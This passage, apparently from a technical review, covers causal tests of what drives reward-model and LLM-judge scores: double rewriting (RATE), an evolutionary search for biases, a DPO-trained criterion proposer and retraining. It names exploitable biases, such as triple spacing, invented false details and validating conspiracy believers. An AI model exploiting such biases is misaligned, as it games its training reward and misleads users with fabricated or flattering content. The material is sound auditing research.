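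The second rewrite is also a check on the rewriter. If rewriting changed only the property, the restored answers would score about the same as the originals. Wang and colleagues can't make this check because, to save money, they used the original answer as the version without the property. Their estimates therefore include any effect of rewriting itself, though this is probably small for a mechanical edit like triple spacing.

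### When the correction works

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions, and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. They present the assumptions as sufficient and don't claim that real rewriters always meet them.

One assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds if the rewriter fixes typos whatever it is asked to do, but not if it changes the facts in only one direction. When GPT-4o was asked to make an answer about a criminal justice degree negative, it changed "able to" to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making the answer positive again restored the meaning and raised the score to 0.109. The corrected estimate (0.070) is about the same as the simple one (0.068), and both include the effect of making the answer false.

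The other assumption is that the accidental changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the property is present. Suppose the judge penalizes missing proportions only in a numbered list, so losing them lowers the score by 0.3 with the steps and not at all without them. The true effect of the steps on the original answer is then 0.9, and correcting it to 0.6 introduces an error.

Errors can also build up with each rewrite. If each of the two rewrites of the kettle answer introduces an error that lowers its score by 0.15, the true effect is 0.75. The simple estimate is then 0.15 too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.15 too low. For answers that start without steps, the corrected estimate is 0.15 too high, so using equal numbers of both kinds of answer cancels the errors in the corrected estimate.

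### How RATE performed

To test RATE where the right answer was known, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, while both its rewrites, with the typos fixed, scored −5.6, so the simple estimate for that review is −2.0 and the corrected one is zero. As the researchers added more typos, the simple estimate and the plain comparison of reviews with and without an opening vowel both became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

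They also used a sentiment classifier as the judge and measured the effect of length, which should again be close to zero. They varied the sample from one in which length and sentiment were unrelated to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain comparison changed greatly, the simple rewriting estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE hardly changed. They then measured the effect of helpfulness on another reward model, ArmoRM, while varying how often helpful answers were also complex. RATE again changed much less than the plain comparison.

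These results show that the correction can work, but the typo experiment is an easy case, since GPT-4o nearly always fixes typos regardless of the instruction. The experiments provide less evidence about properties that a rewriter can't change without changing something else in the same direction.

On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. Their paper includes eight randomly chosen answers rewritten for length, with scores from ArmoRM. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher by the simple rewriting estimate and 0.002 higher by RATE. GPT-4o lengthened one sloppy, lower-case answer about video games, and its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it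 again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain seems to have come from tidying. Eight answers are too few to settle the question, but they show how the simple rewriting estimate can be biased.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to test five properties, with 100 prompts for each. The models tested preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The result for lists is strong evidence that list formatting affects these models' preferences. The result for length is weaker, and one of the paper's examples shows why even 60.1% may be too high. The longer version of a sentence about exercise refers to "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", so lengthening it also added jargon. The double rewrite can't correct for this, because shortening the sentence would probably remove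 the jargon again.

### When prediction and rewriting disagree

A criterion that predicts judgments only because it correlates with another property will fail the causal test. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. People favoured jargon less in rewritten pairs, where other features varied less. One explanation is that jargon in natural answers often comes with real expertise. But the prompts and participants also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

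A criterion can also fail the test because the rewriter makes other changes to the text. Suppose every rewrite tidies the text, which raises its score by 0.3 points, while the property itself raises it by 0.2. Adding the property then raises the score by 0.5, but removing it also raises the score, by 0.1. A test that requires the score to rise when the property is added and fall when it is removed would reject the criterion, even though the property does affect the score. Before discarding a criterion that predicted well, the researcher should apply the double rewrite and read some of the edited texts.

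Screening makes the opposite mistake when a property rarely varies, as with triple spacing. In the final test by Wang and colleagues, four more of the 17 candidates, including ending with "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of the original answers.

Another property can also mask a causal one. In an invented case, numbered steps add 0.6 to an answer's score and a safety warning adds 1.0, but only 20% of answers with steps include a warning, compared with 80% of those without. The average score is then the same for both groups:

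$$0.6+1.0\times(0.2-0.8)=0$$

If the warnings are independent within each pair and the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer with steps wins about 50% of the time, so the screen detects no effect even though rewriting recovers the full 0.6. Controlling for warnings would also reveal the effect, but someone would have to think of including them.

### How strict the screen should be

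These cases are a reason to use a loose screen before a strict causal test, because a causal criterion that the screen rejects is usually never recovered.

The extra rewrites may cost very little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o. At that price, testing a criterion on 200 answers of similar length, with two rewrites each, would cost about 50 cents. Judging can cost more. Wang and colleagues report that calls to their language model judge were their main expense. But testing all 100 candidates may be affordable with a reward model that runs on the researcher's own computer.

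If it isn't, the researcher can lower the threshold. With 20 informative pairs, requiring 14 agreements instead of the 18 required by a Bonferroni correction raises a 75%-accurate criterion's chance of passing from 9% to 79%. About six out of 100 worthless criteria would also pass, and rewriting texts to test those six would cost about $3. The researcher should then correct for multiple tests in the causal test.

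Candidates with too few informative pairs should skip the screen and go straight to rewriting. The researcher should drop a candidate during the screen only if it had plenty of informative pairs and still performed close to chance, both within each type of prompt and after controlling for known properties.

A stricter screen makes sense when the aim is only to explain verdicts the judge has already given. A bias towards something like triple spacing matters more if developers will train a model against the judge, because training could lead the model to write texts unlike any in the sample. Wang and colleagues caution that a model may never learn such a bias if the rewarded texts are too far from what it normally writes, but that is hard to know in advance.

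## Using test results to propose better criteria

Researchers can use a rewriting test to propose new criteria as well as to accept or reject the one tested. If adding "first" and "then" to a kettle answer leaves its score unchanged, while adding numerals raises it, the next candidates should be about numerals. Two systems from 2026 automate this step for reward models. One, by Wang et al., repeatedly varies the candidates that tested best. The other, by He et al., trains a proposer on a record of which of its own suggestions passed.

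### Preferences that a stronger model rejects

Much of what raises a reward is what anyone would want, such as a correct answer. Wang and colleagues search only for biases, which they define by comparing two models. $R(A)$ is the average effect of property $A$ on the reward, as in the first section, and $J(A)$ is the win rate of the version with $A$ when a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the judge. The property is a bias if

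$$R(A)>0\quad\text{and}\quad J(A)<0.5$$

so the reward model must like it and Claude must dislike it. Claude stands in for people, whose opinions on thousands of rewrites would cost too much to collect. This means the search can't find a fault that both models share. It can also flag a property that people like and Claude doesn't, so the researchers read the final candidates and removed any that seemed acceptable.

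### The search loop

The researchers wrote 20 topics, including medical advice, workplace emails and made-up events. A language model turned each topic into user prompts, six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered them, and the reward model scored the answers.

The proposer then reads several answers to one prompt with their scores reversed, so that the answers with the highest rewards appear to be the worst. The researchers ask it what the low-scoring answers have in common, which encourages it to look for faults in answers it might otherwise praise. They don't mention reward model biases in their instructions, because the proposer might then recite the well-known ones. Another language model merges duplicates, leaving 64 candidates per topic.

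In each round, GPT-5 mini first adds each property to existing answers, and the reward model scores the results. The loop drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with those that lower the reward most. Claude then compares only the remaining versions, which saves money, and the loop drops up to 30% of the candidates that Claude most prefers.

The loop keeps the 16 remaining candidates closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The loop gives a language model each of the 16 with its history, and the model writes four variations. The originals stay in the pool, so the next round tests up to 80 candidates on a fresh batch of prompts. After five rounds, ten candidates per topic advance to validation, where GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast rewrite answers to held-out prompts.

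### How the search reached triple spaces

One of the sampled answers to questions about politics happened to contain a typo. This gave the proposer the first in a series of candidates that led to triple spacing.

| Step | Candidate | Change in reward | Claude's win rate for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small typing or spelling mistakes | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | The same word twice in a row | −0.76 | 0.00 |
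| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two candidates lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. They probably stayed in the search because Claude judged them so unfavorably. Repeated words never won a comparison, so only another candidate with a win rate of zero could remove that candidate from the frontier. The next variation targeted the gaps between words instead of the words themselves, and the reward rose. A search that kept only candidates with a positive effect would have dropped this line of candidates at the start.

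In the last step, the reward effect fell by more than half, but part of the fall may be chance because each figure comes from a different batch of at most 32 prompts. Wang and colleagues later tested triple spacing on all the topics, with 240 samples per topic. The reward model gave it higher scores on most, but not all, of the conversational topics that call for plain text.

### What survived the final test

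Only seven of the 20 topics produced candidates that passed validation and the manual check. Those topics supplied the 17 candidates mentioned earlier, ten of which passed on unseen data for both the reward model and Claude. To pass, a candidate had to show its effect with at least two of the three rewriters. The researchers took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it and multiplied it by 17. For example, p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.3 would give 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01 even though the third rewriter produced no clear effect.

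Some of the 17 candidates describe plainly undesirable behaviour, such as claiming to have run a search about a made-up event and reporting its findings, or telling users who bring up conspiracy theories that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism. Others are debatable, such as suggesting that a distressed user speak to a mental health professional.

The paper prints randomly chosen rewrites for five of the candidates, and they show a possible confounder. For three of the five, eight of the nine original answers are short refusals, such as "I can't help with that," or statements that the model can't check something. An extra sentence makes up a large part of such an answer once it is added, and the reward model may score a bare refusal higher with almost any addition. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

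The search also found that, on made-up events, the reward model favoured a brief quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and wrote their own criterion, which asked for specific, subtly false invented details. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, with a margin of 0.51. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the version with invented details about a 93% chance of winning. Claude preferred that version only 15.6% of the time.

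This large effect matters because training against such a reward model could teach a language model to make things up. But the events never happened, so there were no true details to compare with the invented ones. The reward model may reward specific detail whether or not it is true. Adding true details to some answers about real events and false details to others would show whether it favours false details in particular. A person also had to notice that the quotation was a special case of something broader, so it is worth reading the surviving candidates for what they have in common.

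### Deep search against flat search

To find out whether repeated variation helps, Wang and colleagues compared three searches, each with 320 candidates per topic. The deep search had five rounds with four variations per survivor, and the intermediate search had three rounds with eight. The flat search produced all 320 candidates by varying 64 initial ones before any testing, then tested them in a single round.

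They scored each search by adding up the reward effects of its validated candidates, with a discount for repetition:

$$\sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\,e_i\cdot e_j\Big)$$

The candidates are sorted by reward effect, largest first, and $e_i\cdot e_j$ measures the similarity between two candidates' descriptions, where 1 means identical. A candidate with a reward effect of 0.9 points adds only $0.9 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.18$ if its similarity to the most similar earlier candidate is 0.8. The deep search did best and the flat search did worst.

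Because of the cost, the researchers ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any validated candidates to compare. The deep search retested its surviving candidates on new prompts in every round, whereas the flat search chose its ten finalists using one batch of 32 prompts, so some of them probably did well by luck. The comparison would be fairer if the flat search retested its best 50 candidates before choosing finalists. The triple-space ancestry is better evidence than this comparison that varying candidates can find properties a proposer would not have named, though it is a single case.

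### Training a proposer on what passed

The search by Wang and colleagues produces a list of criteria. *RewardExplainer* instead produces a small language model that reads a new pair of scored answers and proposes criteria for it. For each reward model, He and colleagues train a separate proposer in two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o writes criteria for 4,825 pairs, and the small model learns to imitate them. In the second stage, the small model proposes its own criteria for 4,000 pairs, making four attempts at each. Each criterion then goes through the adding and removing tests described earlier, with GPT-5.4 mini as the rewriter. The criteria that pass both tests form the preferred list for that pair, and an equal number of the rest form the rejected list.

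Many of these labels must be wrong, because each criterion gets only one edit in each direction and a score change of any size counts. If random edits raised and lowered the score equally often, a property with no effect would pass both tests a quarter of the time. Training can still work with noisy labels, since random errors don't consistently help any particular kind of criterion pass. A bias in the rewriter would be more damaging because it could do so.

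### Direct preference optimization

The second stage uses direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the better output more likely and the worse one less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists easier implementation and more stable training among its advantages.

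Here the outputs are lists of criteria. For a prompt and two answers $x$, a preferred list $m^+$ and a rejected list $m^-$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(m^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(m^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(m^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(m^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the proposer now gives to a list, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. He and colleagues set $\beta$, which controls how far the proposer can move from its starting point, to 0.1.

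At the start, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred list ten times as likely as before and the rejected list a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49. Pairs of lists that the proposer still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the next adjustment. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a language model's output to degenerate.

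### How many criteria survive intervention

He and colleagues tested the trained proposers on 300 new pairs for each reward model, with three criteria per pair. The table compares GPT-4o with a trained proposer of only 4 billion parameters. "Predicts" means that GPT-5 mini, given only the criterion and the two answers, picked the answer with the higher reward. The last column is the share of criteria that passed both tests divided by the share that predicts.

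| Reward model | Proposer | Passes adding and removing | Predicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% | 48% |
| | Trained, 4 billion | 48.4% | 91.6% | 53% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-4o | 35.0% | 79.2% | 44% |
| | Trained, 4 billion | 41.4% | 86.2% | 48% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 38.1% | 76.9% | 50% |
| | Trained, 4 billion | 42.9% | 86.8% | 49% |

The feedback helped. On FsfairX, the small model passed both tests only 32.3% of the time after the first stage, slightly less than its teacher, but the second stage added 16 points. Larger proposers with 8 and 12 billion parameters did no better there, at 44.4% and 45.4%. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds only for RM-Mistral-7B, where the proposer beat GPT-4o by about six points each time. The larger gain on FsfairX comes from a single run.

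The two main columns use different scales, so the trained proposer's 92% for prediction and 48% for causation can't be compared directly. A criterion needs one correct reading to count as predictive but two successful edits to count as causal. Prediction is also the easier test because each criterion only has to fit the pair that inspired it. GPT-5 mini can declare a tie, which never counts as correct, so a criterion that fits both answers equally well lowers the prediction score.

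The ratio is more informative. A criterion that doesn't distinguish the two answers is unlikely to pass both tests, because the procedure first checks that the higher-scoring answer has the property and that the other lacks it or has less of it. If such criteria never pass, the ratio is the pass rate among criteria that correctly describe a difference. Training raised the ratio by about five points on FsfairX and four on Skywork, but did not raise it on RM-Mistral. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from proposing real differences, and much less from picking the ones that affect the reward model's scores.

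About half the criteria that correctly describe how the winner differs from the loser still fail when a rewriter changes that property alone. The rewriter is probably responsible for some of these failures. GPT-4o's criteria for FsfairX passed the adding test 45.6% of the time and the removing test 43.5% of the time, both below the 50% expected from edits that move the score at random, probably because criteria with no usable edit count as failures. Conversely, some criteria passed by luck and would fail with a second rewrite. The one-half figure is therefore a rough estimate, but it is a good reason to run the causal test even when a criterion predicts well.

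### Retraining the reward model

He and colleagues also used the criteria to repair the reward models. For each model, they took 50 pairs and kept the criteria that passed both tests on pairs where the model disagreed with human choices. GPT-5.5 condensed these criteria into a short list of suspected biases.

RM-Mistral-7B favoured six features: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, going beyond the question, assertive wording and numerical statements of uncertainty. The last two could coexist, though they sound contradictory, because a reward model could score "You should expect around 70%" highly in one answer and an added confidence range highly in another.

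These discoveries were not entirely new. The prompt for generating criteria mentions unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and three of the six are close to these. In addition, about a fifth of the proposer's training pairs came from datasets built around known reward-model faults. Wang and colleagues avoided this kind of hint by not telling their proposer what the search was for.

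The researchers built the new training data by having GPT-4o add one suspected bias at a time to answers that people had rejected. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answer was still better and lacked the bias. This left between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model, which the researchers mixed with the same number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of reward-model faults.

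| Benchmark | Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| | RM-Mistral | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| | Skywork | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Without the control, the targeted data would seem much more effective than they are, because ordinary data alone produced more than half the gain on RewardHackBench for all three models. The targeted data added between two and five points for FsfairX and RM-Mistral on both benchmarks, and less than half a point for Skywork. On JudgeBench, which measures general accuracy, the targeted versions stayed within about 1.3 points of the controls.

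The control rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but it contains no rewritten answers, and training on any rejected answers with superficial improvements might make a reward model more robust. Training a third copy of the model on rewrites that add biases from a published list would show whether the search for criteria contributed anything.

### Cost, reuse and dependence on other models

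Both approaches take a lot of computation because every candidate needs rewrites. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, if each candidate gets one rewrite per prompt, a topic takes about 11,000 rewrites and all 20 topics take about 225,000. Claude then has to compare most of them with the originals. *RewardExplainer* would need up to 96,000 rewrites for four attempts at each of 4,000 pairs, with three criteria per attempt and two edits per criterion. Training the 4-billion-parameter model takes only three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

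Once trained, the proposer can suggest criteria for any number of new pairs without rewriting any texts, which is useful for a developer who wants to investigate thousands of individual scores. But about half or more of its suggestions would fail the test, so claims about the reward model still need to be tested with rewrites. The proposer is also specific to its reward model, and a new version of that model may need a new proposer. The only reusable result of the search is its list of 17 candidates, but retesting them on another reward model would be quick.

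A criterion from *RewardExplainer* passes if it works on one pair, and it has to describe a difference between two existing answers, so the proposer cannot suggest triple spacing unless an answer already contains it. The search averages over many prompts and can propose properties that no sampled answer has. The search seems the better choice for auditing a reward before training a model against it.

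Both methods depend heavily on other language models. In Wang et al.'s search, Claude judges what is undesirable. He et al. use GPT-4o as the teacher, GPT-5.4 mini as the rewriter in training, GPT-5 mini as the rewriter and annotator in evaluation, and GPT-5.5 to summarise the results. All four come from OpenAI, so they may miss the same things.

### Fitting the rewriter's habits

Using test results to propose new criteria can compound an error that would be one false positive in a single causal test. Suppose that a rewriter, when told to put a method into ordered stages, also tends to correct wrong amounts. The corrections raise the score, so the criterion about stages passes. The system learns from this result and proposes more criteria about stages, which pass for the same reason when tested with the same rewriter. After several rounds, the system may be very good at finding instructions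 that make this rewriter improve an answer.

Wang and colleagues ran their search with GPT-5 mini alone, so it could have drifted in this way. Their final test offers some protection, because at least one of the two successful rewriters must come from a different company. They also showed a language model the original and rewritten answers without the criterion and asked it to guess what had changed. The guess nearly always matched the criterion. This makes large side effects unlikely, though the model might overlook a small correction or mention only the most obvious change.

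He and colleagues used different rewriters for training and evaluation, which is better than using the same one, but GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini are closely related and may make the same unrequested changes. Repeating the evaluation with a rewriter from another company would be easy. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite would remove changes that happen in both directions. Running random edits through the adding and removing tests would show how often a criterion passes by luck with a particular rewriter.

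### Judges that choose between texts

Both systems were used to study reward models. The closest equivalent for language models asked to choose between answers is *BiasScope*; the first section described its starting list and lenient pass mark. In each round, Lai and colleagues have a teacher model add known biases to wrong answers. When the judge picks a wrong answer, they save the case with the judge's explanation and ask the judge to explain its mistaken reasoning further. The teacher identifies new biases from these explanations, and those that pass the test on another dataset are added to the list for the next round.

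When the researchers tested after every round, so that only validated biases guided the next round, they found modestly more biases than when they left all testing to the end. They found 29 rather than 27 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 27 rather than 21 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Length is a bigger problem. The added biases raised the error rates of LLaMA and Mistral judges on RewardBench by about 21 points on average, but they also made the wrong answers longer. When Lai and colleagues cut those answers back to roughly their original length, the increase shrank to 2.2 points. They conclude that length isn't the main cause, since answers that had only been lengthened did worse than the originals after the same cut. That comparison suggests that the other biases do have a real effect, because cutting damages an answer, but the effect is probably much smaller than 21 points.

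*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses better statistics but no feedback. It covers seven language models that accept or reject job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. A proposer reads 30 applications and suggests properties that might matter, and a rewriter produces versions with and without each one. The researchers then test whether decisions flip more often in one direction than the other. For example, a more formal tone raised loan approvals by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 for Gemma 3 27B. An automatic check removed 42% of the candidate properties because their rewrites also changed something else. Without such a check, a feedback loop could base new proposals on many confounded results. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adding evolutionary refinement, which would make their method similar to the search for reward models.

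Much other research on language model judges predicts their choices without testing what causes them. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for 87 predefined attributes to the choices of 21 judges. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of an attribute, though agreement on factual accuracy was lower, at 64.2%. The judges' weights differed more than their assessments of the attributes, so a criterion found with one judge is worth testing on others, but its effect may be quite different.

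There seems to be no published system that trains a proposer on two-way rewriting tests of a judge that only chooses between texts. One obstacle is that a single verdict carries much less information than a score. Suppose an answer beats its rival 20% of the time, and adding numbered steps raises the log-odds of winning by 0.5, to a 29% chance. With a reward model that gives the same score every time, two scores are enough to detect the change. With a judge whose verdicts vary at random, a researcher would need about 340 verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Labelling criteria as passed or failed on individual pairs, as He and colleagues do, would therefore take a very large number of verdicts. It looks more practical to average over many pairs, as Wang and colleagues do in their search, and to show the judge both orders for every comparison.
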